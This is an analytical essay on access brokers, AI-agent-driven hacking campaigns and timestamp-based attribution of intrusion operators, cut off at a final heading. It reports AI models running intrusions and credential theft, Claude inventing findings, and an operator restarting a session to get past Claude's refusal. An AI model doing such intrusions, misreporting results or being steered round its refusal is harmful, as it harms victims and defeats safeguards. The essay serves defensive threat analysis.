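Spies can use the same logins that brokers sell to extortionists. Aleksey Belan, whom the FSB approached about Yahoo, was closer to a hired intruder than to a broker, because the officers already had a target in mind. An intelligence officer who bought access anonymously on a forum would leave less evidence than one who hired an intruder, since the seller wouldn't need to know the buyer's identity.

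Conti's leaked chats show how hard it is to recognize such a customer. In August 2020, a stranger broke into a server belonging to one of the group's leaders and left a contact address. When the leader wrote to him, the stranger asked whether the group took orders to break into particular networks. The leader guessed that the stranger was a researcher or a hacker working for a government, but the chats do not show whether he was right.

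Brokers' listings don't show who buys the access either. Government bodies were the most common type of victim in Rapid7's sample, at 14 per cent of offers, but spies, extortionists and people who sell stolen data are all obvious customers for such access. Even when spies and criminals are found in the same network, they may have bought the same stolen password separately or used the same publicly known flaw.

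A spy service that buys access saves time and hides its involvement, but it takes on a risk that matters less to an extortionist. The broker may also sell the login to a ransomware gang, which could then lock the network and draw in investigators just as the spies begin reading email.

### Six hours and 23,800 secrets

Much of a broker's work is searching for weak points, trying passwords and sorting the results, all of which suit automation. In the second quarter of 2026, Google's Mandiant unit investigated a break-in to an organization's cloud servers by an attacker who was probably after money. The attacker used a coding chatbot, a prompt and written instructions to set up a team of AI agents on those servers. In under six hours, the agents planned, built and ran a campaign that captured thousands of third parties' passwords and other credentials, Help Net Security reports. They managed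 the scanning, fixed errors and kept changing the network addresses they used. The traffic came from the first victim's legitimate addresses.

The six hours do not include the attacker's own break-in to the cloud servers. The agents also followed playbooks he had prepared, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). The campaign is good evidence that agents can search and steal quickly, but weaker evidence that they can do so without a human supplying access and playbooks.

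Google also found an exposed server running a system called Recon, with files of instructions and memory for AI agents. Soon after the discovery, the exposed directory became a working dashboard for checking and managing more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys to cloud and AI services. Google considers the cost of advanced models and computing power one of the main barriers for attackers who want to use AI. With a stolen key, an attacker can run a model at someone else's expense.

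The Recon dashboard's 23,800 secrets are few compared with the 3.3 billion records that infostealers collected in 2025. But the system did part of a broker's job by checking them, since a checked login is worth more than a line in an unsorted list. Neither case shows agents doing the harder parts, which are gaining administrator rights, judging what a victim could pay and finding a buyer who trusts the seller.

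Ian Gray of the intelligence firm Flashpoint told Help Net Security that criminals in 2025 still had trouble linking automated steps reliably, because they were combining tools that weren't designed to work together. In August 2026, the PaperCut attacker's agents broke into at least 395 organizations, more than the access listings ZeroFox counted in the first quarter.

### Would cheap entry shrink the market?

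Suppose an AI system lets the invented affiliate find his own way in after one working day instead of two weeks, while each attack still takes two weeks. The most he should pay a broker falls from $10,000 to about $1,800, so the $2,000 login is no longer worth buying. He also avoids the fraud, the guarantor's fee and the danger that police will seize the forum. Prices for basic access have fallen and some gangs now find their own entry, which fits this account, but both trends could have other causes. Darkweb IQ, for example, described an oversupply, which infostealers alone could produce.

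There are also reasons to expect a larger market. Someone whose agents break into 395 organizations in one campaign can't extort them all himself, and the easiest way to profit from the rest is to sell access to them. The number of possible customers is growing too. Check Point, a security company, counted 117 ransomware groups with at least one claimed victim in the third quarter of 2026, up from 91 in the second, and 42 of them had never appeared before. New groups may need to buy access until they can get their own.

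Payment and price data give some support to this view. Chainalysis has found that brokers receive about the same total each year, while the average price of basic access has fallen by about two thirds. If both figures covered the same sales, brokers would now be selling about three times as many logins. But Chainalysis' total also includes expensive access, so the real increase could be much smaller.

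Cheap automated entry will probably hurt sellers of basic logins most, because their customers can replace them most easily. Other brokers sell administrator rights, or access to a supplier that connects to many customers, which still take more work to obtain. Some entry also depends on persuading insiders to help, and a bribed employee may know which systems matter. Flashpoint recorded 91,321 posts and discussions about recruiting insiders in 2025.

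The size of the market will also depend on how much AI speeds up the affiliate's work after he gets in. If it cuts the search and the attack to one day each, the price limit returns to $10,000. He can then attack ten times as many networks, and he has to find or buy access to each one.

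## Operators inside the victim's network

The attackers targeting the pump maker have bought a login, and one evening the affiliate uses it. He sees an employee's desktop, some shared folders and a list of machines with names like SRV-07. He is now the operator, but he doesn't know how the network is laid out.

The operator first has to work out whose account he has, which machines it can reach and what security software is running. The login might lead to a decoy that defenders built to study intruders. Next he has to decide what matters. He can't tell from a name like SRV-07 whether a server holds the designs for next year's pumps or old canteen menus. An extortionist also looks for backups, because a company that can restore its files has less reason to pay.

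Almost everything an operator does to learn about the network carries a risk. Commands leave records, wrong passwords can lock an account, and an administrator may notice if he copies a very large amount of data. How much risk he should take depends on what he already has and how soon he plans to leave.

Unlike a spy, who might prefer to stay in the network indefinitely, a ransomware operator also has to decide when to stop spreading and lock the files. He can lock them with half the network under his control, or spend another week on the rest and perhaps lose all his access.

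### Why scripts couldn't do the job

A script is a list of commands prepared in advance, so it can handle only situations its author foresaw. Attackers have long used scripts to scan networks and test passwords, but a person had to read the results and choose the next step. According to *To Stop AI-Powered Adversaries, Defenders Must Fight Fire with Fire*, a sales post by the security company CrowdStrike, attackers had to start and check each phase by hand, which limited how fast they could work and how many victims they could manage.

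Networks differ, and their responses are ambiguous. When a server refuses a connection, the password may be wrong, the server may be broken, or a defender may have just shut the operator out. A script can try again or give up, but a person can also remember an email he read an hour ago and try something else.

Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike says an operator working by hand typically sends up to 40 commands an hour (The Vanguard USA, 2026). That is one every 90 seconds. Typing a command usually takes seconds, so the operator probably spends most of the hour reading and thinking.

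Operators probably do most of the work in a long campaign, although the evidence is indirect. A developer can write one tool for many victims, while an operator has to learn each network from the beginning. Sam Rubin of Unit 42, the incident-response arm of Palo Alto Networks, described an intrusion in which an attacker's agents exploited 50 vulnerabilities and attack paths in 10 hours. He estimated that people would have needed a couple of weeks, according to IT Brew's *CrowdStrike CEO*.

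A language model can read an unfamiliar error message and suggest what to try next. To act on the suggestion, it needs a harness, which is software that lets it run commands. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* describes ARTEX as a harness with a shared record of discoveries and a planner that divides an intrusion among several agents.

### GTG-1002

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, a programming tool that lets Anthropic's Claude model run commands. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions but did not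 say how many people were behind them.

A person specified the target, and several instances of Claude then examined its systems, looked for weaknesses, and wrote and tested exploits. Once inside, they collected passwords, worked out which systems each one opened, and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. They also kept notes, so the work could resume days later without anyone having to reconstruct what had been done. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

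People stepped in at a few points to approve the move from reconnaissance to attack, authorize the use of stolen passwords to reach more machines, and decide which data to take and keep. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude spent two to six hours copying and sorting a database, which a person then reviewed in five to twenty minutes.

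If the short reviews were paired with the short runs, people accounted for about 3 to 5 per cent of the working time in these examples. Anthropic estimates that people contributed 10 to 20 per cent of the effort across the whole campaign. Choosing targets and checking whether Claude's findings were correct may explain some of the difference.

Claude's claims needed checking because it often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. The estimate of 80 to 90 per cent therefore measures how much of the work Claude did, including work that was useless.

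The group also seems to have kept some division of labor among people. Anthropic found evidence that the group passed its access to other teams for longer operations after the first intrusions had met their goals. The report details the agents' break-ins and searches, but not the long-term monitoring that followed, which matters most to a spy who wants to read a ministry's mail.

### CrowdStrike's four attackers

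Between May and August 2026, CrowdStrike found four attackers, all using Claude, who let AI agents choose and carry out steps in their intrusions. According to the Japanese outlet Mynavi News, the attackers had left their systems in open directories, which are server folders that anyone can read. The technology site kv.by has more details on the attackers and their victims.

| Attacker | How the agents worked | What people did | Result |
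|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish and English speaker | A "Supervisor" agent chose each step and an "Executor" carried it out | Wrote the plan of attack | Attacked at least 15 medical organizations in Argentina; stole passwords, and medical records from at least one |
| Probable Chinese speaker | One system worked almost alone; another divided tasks among specialized agents | Built both systems and set more than 20 targets | Broke into government bodies in two countries |
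| Indonesian with limited skills | Claude Code used 819 ready-made "skills", mostly from public sources | Collected the skills and pushed the model to keep trying | Broke into several Indonesian government domains and some companies |
| Russian-speaking group | One command started a seven-stage process | Designed the process | Took corporate customers' data from an American software vendor; broke into a government domain |

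The Supervisor and Executor split the operator's job into deciding what to do and doing it. This probably kept the output of the Executor's commands from filling the Supervisor's working memory, which left room there for the plan. But the Supervisor picked its next step from a plan that a person had written, so it made fewer judgments than its title suggests.

The Indonesian case is the most informative about skill. The operator knew only the basics of security, and the agent supplied much of the skill he lacked. Sometimes it gave up and he had to push it to continue, which takes persistence but not much knowledge of networks. His success also depended on how well his victims had protected themselves.

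CrowdStrike thinks, with moderate confidence, that agents may be turning basic intrusions into a commodity. It found that the agents often reached their goals within an hour. The first three attackers appear to have worked alone, but a folder on a server can't show how many people were using it.

### Vapor Panda's eleven days

Vapor Panda is a China-linked spying group that CrowdStrike has tracked since 2021. It began using ARTEX on 17 October 2026. Over 11 days, a single controller, the system directing the agents, attacked more than 200 organizations in at least 14 countries. The targets included foreign ministries, telecom companies and American defense and semiconductor firms.

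Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) describes a main agent that handed work to planners and workers. In one intrusion, the planners processed about 1.4 billion tokens (fragments of words). Much of this text was probably repeated, since a model is usually given the earlier record again at each step.

CrowdStrike recovered transcripts in which an operator told the agents, in Chinese, to obtain administrators' passwords and to list which machines had security software. In one case he asked for Windows machines without CrowdStrike's product, presumably because he thought they were safer to work on. The transcripts show that a human operator was in charge, but several people could have taken turns.

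At a Greek government body, the operator gave the agents stolen material they could not have found in the network. Somebody had kept these old files and seen that they were useful here. One file, from 2022, contained the mail server's keys, which the organization had probably never changed. The agents used the keys to pose as an administrator and read mailboxes. In one user's sent mail, they found settings for remote access. They combined these with another key, which the operator said came from an email leak in May 2024, to reach the internal network.

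CrowdStrike confirmed that Vapor Panda kept working inside nine organizations after breaking in, and had installed a backdoor, a hidden way to return. The company told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 of the targets were compromised, but it has only moderate confidence in some of those intrusions, so the nine confirmed cases are better evidence of what agents can do in an operator's job.

Meyers said that commands could exceed 1,500 an hour with ARTEX, almost forty times the rate of a person working by hand. The number of commands is a poor measure of progress because an agent may try ten routes where an experienced operator would try the most likely one. It is also unclear whether the figure covers one victim or several at once. CyberScoop reported requests as often as every ten seconds, or only 360 an hour, so a single request may have contained several commands.

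In its own report, quoted in National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*, CrowdStrike concludes more modestly that the system "likely enables a single operator" to use more techniques against more targets than would be feasible by hand.

### One hacker and 1,200 websites

Another campaign that autumn needed much less direction. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security firm NorForge, found about two dozen systems that were running Cairn and that hackers had left open to the internet. PYMNTS's *Hackers Use AI Agents to Do Hacking for Them* (2026) describes Cairn as a free platform that coordinates AI agents once someone gives it a target and an objective. From about 2 October, Fagerland could watch the agents at work.

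The most prolific user was a Chinese speaker who attacked online shops and company websites in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan, according to the Reuters account in NDTV's *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*. The hacker described the preferred tactics in fewer than 100 Chinese characters and left the rest to AI agents. Between 25 September and mid-October, the agents tried more than 1,200 sites and broke into over 100, at an estimated cost of $5,000, or about $50 per breach.

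A successful break-in typically took 23 hours. The hacker completed a hundred in about three weeks, a total of 2,300 hours, which is more than a year's work for one person. In one case the agents found no weakness in a large company's main application, so they searched for related systems, discovered a control panel and spent hours finding a way through it. The operation impressed Fagerland, who has worked in security for nearly three decades.

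What the hacker gained is less clear. Reuters could not establish how much data left the victims' systems. The farm equipment maker Deere had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information. The home appliance maker SharkNinja lost control of a separate site that held only product support information. The campaign is good evidence that agents can break in on their own, but it shows little about how they would operate inside a company's internal network.

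Realtid's *Hackare lät AI-agenter bryta sig in hos över 100 bolag*, citing Quartz, puts the typical success rate of the AI hacking tools that NorForge followed at about 10 per cent. Criminals who will accept any victim can work with that rate, but it is too low for an intelligence officer ordered to break into a particular ministry.

### Two closer views of the work inside

In June 2026, a suspected ransomware operator used Claude Code during intrusions into six organizations. The security firm Gambit believes, with medium confidence, that he worked with The Gentlemen, a group founded by a former Qilin affiliate. This is the closest real case to the invented attack on the pump maker.

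Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* describes an operator who asked Claude which of a victim's databases mattered most. Claude ranked them and picked out the live production database and the store of client documents. At his request, it prepared copies of two databases, and he took one. The operator only had to ask the question, judge whether the ranking made sense, and give the orders.

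Claude was less reliable at judging risk. At an Australian energy utility, it tried to change the firewall's settings. When that failed, it downloaded the whole configuration, edited it and put it back, and the firewall became unreachable. A human operator might have made the same mistake, but a cautious one would probably have worried about alerting the utility's administrators. In other networks, Claude left descriptions and labels that could have exposed the attack.

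The security firm Kaspersky investigated a campaign in which Chinese-speaking attackers broke into educational institutions in Africa and Latin America by hand. They looked around for about a day, then did nothing for two weeks. After they installed a software agent controlled by a language model, the agent secured its access and examined the machine in two minutes, then spent about five hours mapping the network. A few days later, it spread to other machines, collected passwords and exported a database in under an hour.

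The agent took three to four days to gain control of administrator accounts for the whole network, but the activities that Kaspersky timed add up to only about six hours. The agent may have spent the rest of the time waiting for an opportunity or for a person to return.

### Reasons for doubt

Nearly all these accounts come from companies with something to sell. CrowdStrike's advice after the Vapor Panda campaign included deploying software such as its own. In its sales post, CrowdStrike repeats Anthropic's figure of 80 to 90 per cent and calls the change an "exponential transformation". Anthropic's interest is more mixed, since it had to admit that spies were using its product. But it also argues in its report that defenders need Claude because attackers can use it.

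Anthropic also published little that outsiders could check. Its report has no server addresses or malware samples that would let defenders look for GTG-1002 in their own records. It bases the 80 to 90 per cent figure on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity, but doesn't show the calculation. The company could see what went through its own model but saw less of what the people using it did, and would not have known if they had spent days arguing about targets among themselves.

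The evidence from 2026 is better. CrowdStrike published traces that defenders can search for after a Vapor Panda attack. Reuters identified the Cairn hacker's victims from the hacker's own activity, and several companies confirmed an incident. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that Amazon recorded ARTEX agents attacking its decoy systems between 3 October and 5 November. Competing companies have therefore reported similar activity from different evidence, which makes it hard to dismiss all of it as marketing.

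Much of this evidence comes from the four attackers' open directories and the Cairn control panels, which researchers found because nobody had protected them. More disciplined groups would be harder to find and may use agents more sparingly or more skillfully.

The agents can also be very noisy. In one campaign, a China-aligned group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940 used ARTEX to try passwords on many accounts, with more than 151,000 failed attempts at a rate of up to 2,900 a minute. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports Microsoft's finding that ARTEX does not try to hide its behavior by default. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thinks such systems "trade stealth for speed", though it warns that later ones may be quieter.

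But noisy activity helps defenders only if they are monitoring for it at the time. In one case, an agent went from searching public code for passwords to taking data from a victim's cloud storage in five minutes. A security team that checked the records the next morning would find evidence of the theft but be too late to stop it.

Skeptics also question how new or autonomous the attacks are. iTnews cites Rohit Nambiar of Google's Threat Intelligence Group, who called the Vapor Panda campaign a warning shot from "skids", unskilled hackers who rely on other people's tools. He saw no evidence yet of hacking with no human involved, although Google has since reported exploit_agent, which attacked without human approval. Meyers considers Vapor Panda sophisticated, but he told Korean reporters that the agents mainly increase the speed and scale of existing methods, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's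 *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*.

The two sources disagree about Vapor Panda's skill, but neither claims that the agents invented a new kind of attack. An operator mostly applies familiar methods to an unfamiliar network, and agents that can do that against 200 organizations are useful even if no single intrusion would impress an expert.

### The decisions people kept

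People set the goal in all these campaigns and usually chose the victims, but they differed in how much they left to the agents. GTG-1002's operators approved the important steps, Vapor Panda's operators gave orders along the way, and the Cairn hacker gave a short instruction and let the agents carry it out.

AI agents already help decide which data matters. Claude sorted the data GTG-1002 stole before a person approved what to take. Earlier, in August 2025, Anthropic had reported a hacker who extorted at least 17 companies and used Claude to help decide which data to collect, according to Semafor's *Hackers use Anthropic’s AI in large-scale cybercrime attempt* (2025). An agent can often recognize a customer database or a set of designs, but it has more difficulty recognizing that the organization using it already has a copy, or that a minister's dull email answers a question someone recently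 asked.

People also had to keep the agents working. During one of the suspected ransomware operator's intrusions, Claude refused to continue because the target was a live system whose owner had not clearly authorized the work. The operator had to start a new session to get it to resume. An employee can also refuse on moral grounds, and may report the intrusion to the police.

Deciding when to stop is the judgment that agents have taken over least. The Russian-speaking group's agents followed seven stages that people had set. GTG-1002 passed on its access once it had met its goals. The Cairn operator wanted to keep access to shopping and payment systems for later, according to ynet's *עם כמה פקודות בסינית וצבא סוכני AI*. None of these accounts describes an agent deciding for itself that it had taken enough and should leave before someone noticed.

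People also still handled what came after the theft. The hacker who used ARTEX against the South Korean financial institutions, apparently working alone, asked Claude to help find Telegram groups where he could sell the data. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* describes the request but no sale.

Approving each attack takes little time when there are few targets. If an agent works for four hours and then needs ten minutes of a person's time, as in the longer runs of Anthropic's first example, one person could oversee about 24 intrusions at once. A single ten-minute review of each of the Cairn hacker's 1,200 sites would have taken 200 hours, or five full working weeks, and the hacker had been active for three weeks.

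## What operators' timestamps show about shifts and working hours

Each time the affiliate in the pump maker's network logs in or runs a command, some machine records the time. After a few weeks, these records may show when he usually starts work and when he sleeps. In longer campaigns, analysts use such records to estimate the operators' time zone, whether they keep office hours and whether anyone takes over at night.

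### Whose clock to trust

Attackers control some of the clocks involved. They can't change the others, but they can choose when to act.

| Event | Whose clock gives the time | How an attacker can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Login to a relay or control server | The server | Log in at unusual hours, or edit the log on a server he controls |
| Command in the victim's network | The victim's machine | Delete or edit records after gaining administrator rights |
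| Compiling malware (turning code into a program that runs) | The developer's own computer | Set the clock wrong, or change the time stored in the file |
| Registering a domain or changing where it points | The company that manages the domain | Act at unusual hours |
| Chat message | The chat service | Write at unusual hours |

Compile times are the easiest timestamps to forge because the developer controls the clock. They also reflect the developer's working hours, and the operator may be a different person who works different hours.

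Victims often lack the records that analysts need. The security company Sophos (2026) found that cases in which victims had not kept logs long enough doubled in a year. The main cause was firewalls that keep logs for only seven days by default, or in some cases 24 hours. Seven days of logs cover just one weekend, too little to establish that operators rest on Saturdays.

### Estimating the time zone

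The analyst first converts every time to UTC, the world's reference time, because servers in Hamburg and Houston record the same moment as different hours. The analyst then counts the events in each hour and on each weekday. Counting sessions is safer than counting commands, since one busy evening could otherwise outweigh a month of quiet ones. Finally, for each possible offset from UTC, the analyst calculates the share of events that fall within an assumed working day.

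Suppose spies have also been reading the pump maker's email, and its servers recorded 120 of their logins on weekdays over two months:

| UTC hour | 23 | 00 | 01 | 02 | 03 | 04 | 05 | 06 | 07 | 08 | 09 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logins | 1 | 6 | 14 | 16 | 12 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 14 | 12 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

If the spies work from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m., the offsets compare as follows:

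| Offset | Logins in the working day | Share |
|---|---|---|
| UTC+3 | 56 | 46.7% |
| UTC+7 | 94 | 78.3% |
| UTC+8 | 105 | 87.5% |
| UTC+9 | 104 | 86.7% |
| UTC+10 | 93 | 77.5% |

This rules out Moscow (UTC+3) if the spies keep ordinary hours, but it can't distinguish China (UTC+8) from Japan or Korea (UTC+9). Switching from UTC+8 to UTC+9 drops the seven logins in the 09 hour and adds the six in the 00 hour, while every other login counts the same way. The choice between them therefore depends on thirteen logins, and a couple of late evenings could reverse the result.

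More data would not fully solve the problem. Let *s* be the hour the working day starts and *k* the offset from UTC. The calculation adds up the logins in the nine hours that begin at *s* − *k* in UTC, so the result depends only on *s* − *k*. A 9 a.m. start at UTC+9 gives the same share as an 8 a.m. start at UTC+8. If the analyst assumes that the spies start at eight, the best offset becomes UTC+7, the offset used in Vietnam and Thailand.

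Lunch breaks, public holidays and clock changes can also help locate operators. The dip in the 04 hour UTC looks like lunch, which would be at noon in China and one o'clock in Japan. Public holidays differ between countries that share a time zone, and so do clock changes. An office in Berlin that opens at nine opens an hour earlier in UTC in summer, while one in Shanghai opens at the same UTC hour all year. Even when the UTC offset is certain, it doesn't identify a country, since Taiwan, Singapore, the Philippines and Perth share UTC+8 with China.

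### Telling one shift from two

A single office shift should produce a block of activity lasting eight to ten hours, with a dip for lunch and little activity on weekends. Two shifts should produce a block of about 16 hours, ideally with a change of accounts or habits in the middle. But one person who works mornings in March and evenings in April produces the same long block when the timestamps are combined, so analysts have to check whether it appears on individual days.

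Keeping one seat filled for all 168 hours of the week takes at least five people working 40 hours each. Such a team's timestamps should continue through nights, weekends and holidays, though a script left running would look similar. The timestamps of someone with a second job should fall into two blocks at different hours, with different victims or tools in each.

### APT1's office day

Mandiant (2013) analyzed seven years of intrusions against nearly 150 victims by a spying group it called APT1. It traced the group to Shanghai and connected it to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. The report counted 1,905 remote-desktop logins to the group's servers but, as the news site Security Affairs notes, did not analyze their hours or weekdays. Mandiant's new owner, FireEye, published that analysis in 2014, after the United States charged five alleged members of the unit.

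Between January 2011 and January 2013, 97.5 per cent of APT1's logins were on weekdays in Chinese time, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FireEye Backs Washington with New APT1 Data Linking Attacks to China*. About 75 per cent were between 8 a.m. and noon or between 2 and 6 p.m. If the group had logged in evenly throughout the week, those figures would have been about 71 and 33 per cent. The gap between noon and 2 p.m. also matches the two-hour lunch break of Chinese government offices.

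Another 15 per cent of the logins, or about 285, came between 7 and 10 p.m. The hourly rate was slightly more than half that of office hours, so evening work was common. It may have been overtime or a smaller second shift, but the published totals don't show which because they don't link logins to individuals.

FireEye compared its results with evidence from the American charges, in which prosecutors had charted when members of the unit changed where their domain names pointed between 2008 and 2013. Those changes also peaked around 8 a.m. Shanghai time, fell for about two hours at lunch, picked up again until 6 p.m. and were rare on weekends. FireEye concluded that the group either worked normal hours in China or was going to "painstaking lengths" to look as if it did.

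Security Affairs objected that another government could have worked Chinese hours as a diversion. The second set of data mainly makes a recording error unlikely. It doesn't really answer the objection, since a careful imitator would have produced both patterns.

A better argument against imitation is the effort it would have required. People on the American east coast would have had to work from early evening until about dawn for years. They would also have needed to route their logins through Shanghai, because 98 per cent of the 832 internet addresses were Chinese, and to use a Chinese keyboard setting, which appeared in 97 per cent of the sessions. However, imitators in Taiwan, which shares China's time zone, could have worked normal hours.

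### APT41's evenings

APT41, the Chinese group that both spies and steals for profit, seems to have worked two schedules. Mandiant's *APT41, A Dual Espionage and Cyber Crime Operation* compares attacks on video game companies, which were often for money, with attacks on other targets, which were almost certainly for the state. The attacks on game companies were most frequent between 6 p.m. and 7 a.m. China time, and the other attacks between 2 and 10 p.m. Mandiant takes this as some indication that the hackers were moonlighting.

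The espionage hours, 2 to 10 p.m. in China, are 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. in Moscow, so an analyst who knew only those hours and assumed an office day would have wrongly placed the spies in Russia. Mandiant instead compares the hours with the schedule of Chinese technology workers, who often work from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week. The hours fit that schedule better than an office day in China, but they would also fit such a long day in several time zones to the west. The case for China depends more on other evidence, such as malware that only Chinese spying groups were known to use.

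The hackers may have worked at night because the administrators of their targets had gone home, rather than because they were moonlighting. Many of the game companies were in East and Southeast Asia, where it was also night. Compile times help distinguish the two explanations because a developer has no reason to wait for the victim to sleep. Malware for suspected moneymaking operations mostly had compile times between 7 p.m. and midnight, which supports the idea of a second job. But its compile times overlapped considerably with those of the espionage malware, and the developers could have forged the timestamps.

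One of the hackers, Zhang Xuguang, had also advertised his hours when offering his services on forums, saying he was online from 4 p.m. to 6 a.m. This is direct evidence of night work, but from only one man. The work could also fit into an evening, since in one case the group created tens of millions of dollars' worth of a game's virtual currency in less than three hours.

Mandiant warns that the hours come from several years of data and are not a daily schedule. Its chart gives no event counts, so readers can't tell how much activity each hour represents. The two blocks also overlap between 6 and 10 p.m., so the time of an attack in that window is weak evidence of its purpose.

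### When the victim keeps the same hours

Spies often attack neighboring countries, where the working day is nearly the same as their own, so activity during office hours may show either when the operators work or when they have to deal with people at the victim organization.

The group GREYVIBE has attacked Ukrainian soldiers, officials and businesses since at least August 2025. Design flaws in its malware let the security firm WithSecure watch its operators for several months. Hassan Nejad (2026) reports in *GREYVIBE* that they were less active between midnight and early morning in Moscow, but does not say how many events the analysis covers. The lull shows only that the operators were probably asleep. It can't distinguish Moscow from Kyiv, which is never more than an hour behind.

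Some of GREYVIBE's work depended on when its victims were active. The group ran fake Ukrainian adult club websites with a live-call feature and built a control panel for the "girl" operators who answered. These operators would have had to be available when the men they targeted were likely to call.

The conclusion that GREYVIBE works on Moscow time therefore relies on other evidence. The group had set its computers and some of its control servers to Moscow time, and its members wrote to each other in Russian. One member apparently used a translation service to translate Russian into Ukrainian. Attackers can fake a clock setting, but this group doesn't seem to have hidden its activity carefully, since it uploaded its own test malware to a public scanning site.

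Public holidays can distinguish two countries' work schedules even when their working hours are similar. Sophos' *Operation Crimson Palace* describes three sets of suspected Chinese hacking activity in the network of a Southeast Asian government organization in 2023. Most of the activity took place between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. China time, Monday to Friday, which was close to the victim's own working day. In June, the set that Sophos calls Charlie had its busiest and noisiest day on a public holiday in the victim's country, so the hackers were not following the victim's calendar. Sophos suggests that they saved this work for a day when few people would respond.

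The three sets also had different working weeks. Alpha was busiest on Fridays, and Charlie was busiest between noon and 6 p.m. from Monday to Wednesday. Bravo appeared for only three weeks and mostly worked from Tuesday to Thursday. The three sets rarely did much on the same day, and Alpha stopped for three days during Charlie's burst of activity in June.

Sophos thinks the sets were either separate teams working together or parts of a single group. Three unconnected teams would probably have been busy on the same days more often. But Sophos could see only the machines that ran its software, so a team that seemed inactive may have been working elsewhere in the network. Bravo's three weeks of activity are also too few to establish a regular schedule.

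### Ransomware at night

Extortionists have a reason to work when the victim's staff are away, because nobody may notice the locked files until morning. Sophos found that attackers deployed 88 per cent of ransomware and carried out 79 per cent of data theft outside business hours. Help Net Security's *Ransomware activity peaks outside business hours* (2026) reports that the Sophos study covered 661 incidents in 70 countries between November 2024 and October 2025, not all of them involving ransomware.

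These figures are less striking than they look, because most of the week falls outside business hours. If business hours are nine to five on weekdays, they cover 40 of 168 hours, and attackers who chose their times at random would still deploy 76 per cent of their ransomware outside them. A figure of 88 per cent means that attackers deployed ransomware at slightly more than twice the hourly rate outside business hours as during them. The figure for copying data is barely above the 76 per cent expected by chance.

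Even if attackers do prefer to strike during the victim's night, they may be working during their own day. In winter, 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. in Moscow is 1 to 9 a.m. in New York, so a ransomware gang could keep ordinary Russian office hours and lock an American company's files while its employees slept.

Comparing attack times across victims in different time zones would help show whether a gang is keeping its own working hours or timing attacks to suit the victim's. The same Moscow working day runs from 7 a.m. to 3 p.m. in Berlin, so a gang that locks German companies' files at 2 a.m. Berlin time is probably fitting its schedule to the victim. If the attacks stay at the same UTC hours wherever the victims are, they more likely reflect the gang's own day. Sophos' published percentages combine all the countries, so they don't allow this comparison.

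An attacker may not need to work many unsociable hours. Sophos found that intruders take 3.4 hours to reach Active Directory, the system that manages accounts on a Windows network. The affiliate attacking the pump maker could log in when the staff leave at 6 p.m. and reach Active Directory by 9:30.

### Operators in another country

Working hours may follow an employer's time zone even when the worker lives elsewhere. For example, the Department of Justice (2025) alleged that North Korean remote workers controlled company laptops that helpers kept in American homes. If such a worker also had to attend meetings during the company's day, both the laptop's location and the worker's hours would point to the wrong country.

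Analysts therefore look for evidence that doesn't depend on the time of day. Google found that APT40, a group linked to the Chinese province of Hainan, kept operating hours centered on Chinese time and had also registered some of its domains through Chinese resellers. A log on an exposed server showed that someone had managed it from an IP address in Hainan, and that every login had come from a computer with Chinese language settings. Each clue would be fairly easy to fake, but an imitator would have had to fake all of them consistently.

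### What agents do to the evidence

An AI agent can work all night, so a victim's logs may no longer show when the attacker sleeps. The effect depends on how long the agent can run unattended. If an operator starts agents at various times during a nine-hour day and each runs for four hours, activity covers 13 hours and leaves an 11-hour gap at night. If each runs for 15 hours or more, the gap disappears. Successful break-ins by the Cairn hacker's agents typically took 23 hours.

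The operator would still start runs and approve steps during their own day. An agent that finishes its reconnaissance at 2 a.m. and needs permission to attack has to wait until someone wakes up. Analysts could therefore ignore most of the commands and count only the times when a run begins or resumes after a long pause. In the Kaspersky case, the times when the agent resumed work might show whether it had been waiting for a person during its long pauses.

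An analyst could plot the times of a human operator's instructions separately from those of the AI agents' actions, then check whether the instructions show a gap at lunchtime. Nobody appears to have published such a test on a real campaign, but the necessary records probably exist. CrowdStrike's transcripts of Vapor Panda's attacks contain both the operator's instructions and the agents' work, and AI companies can see when users send prompts to their models. Victims usually can't run the test because they see only the commands that reach their machines. AI companies also have no record of the prompts when attackers run a model on their own computers.

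The GREYVIBE group used language models to build its websites, malware and control servers, and to write commands for use inside victims' networks, yet its activity still dropped at night. This suggests that human working hours remain visible in a group's activity despite heavy use of AI, as long as people are still giving the commands. It doesn't show what would happen if the group handed the operator's job to AI agents.

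AI agents also make working hours easier to fake. FireEye could argue that imitating Shanghai's office hours would have taken painstaking effort, because people would have had to stay up night after night. An attacker can tell an agent to work only from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. Shanghai time and to stop for lunch. The timing of human instructions is harder to disguise, but an operator can write them in advance and schedule them.

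The remaining human events may also be too few to analyze. GTG-1002's operators had three main decisions to make in each attack and roughly 30 targets. If they made each decision once per target, they would have left about 90 timestamps, fewer than the 120 logins in the invented example. The real number was probably smaller because most of the attacks failed.

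## Infrastructure managers

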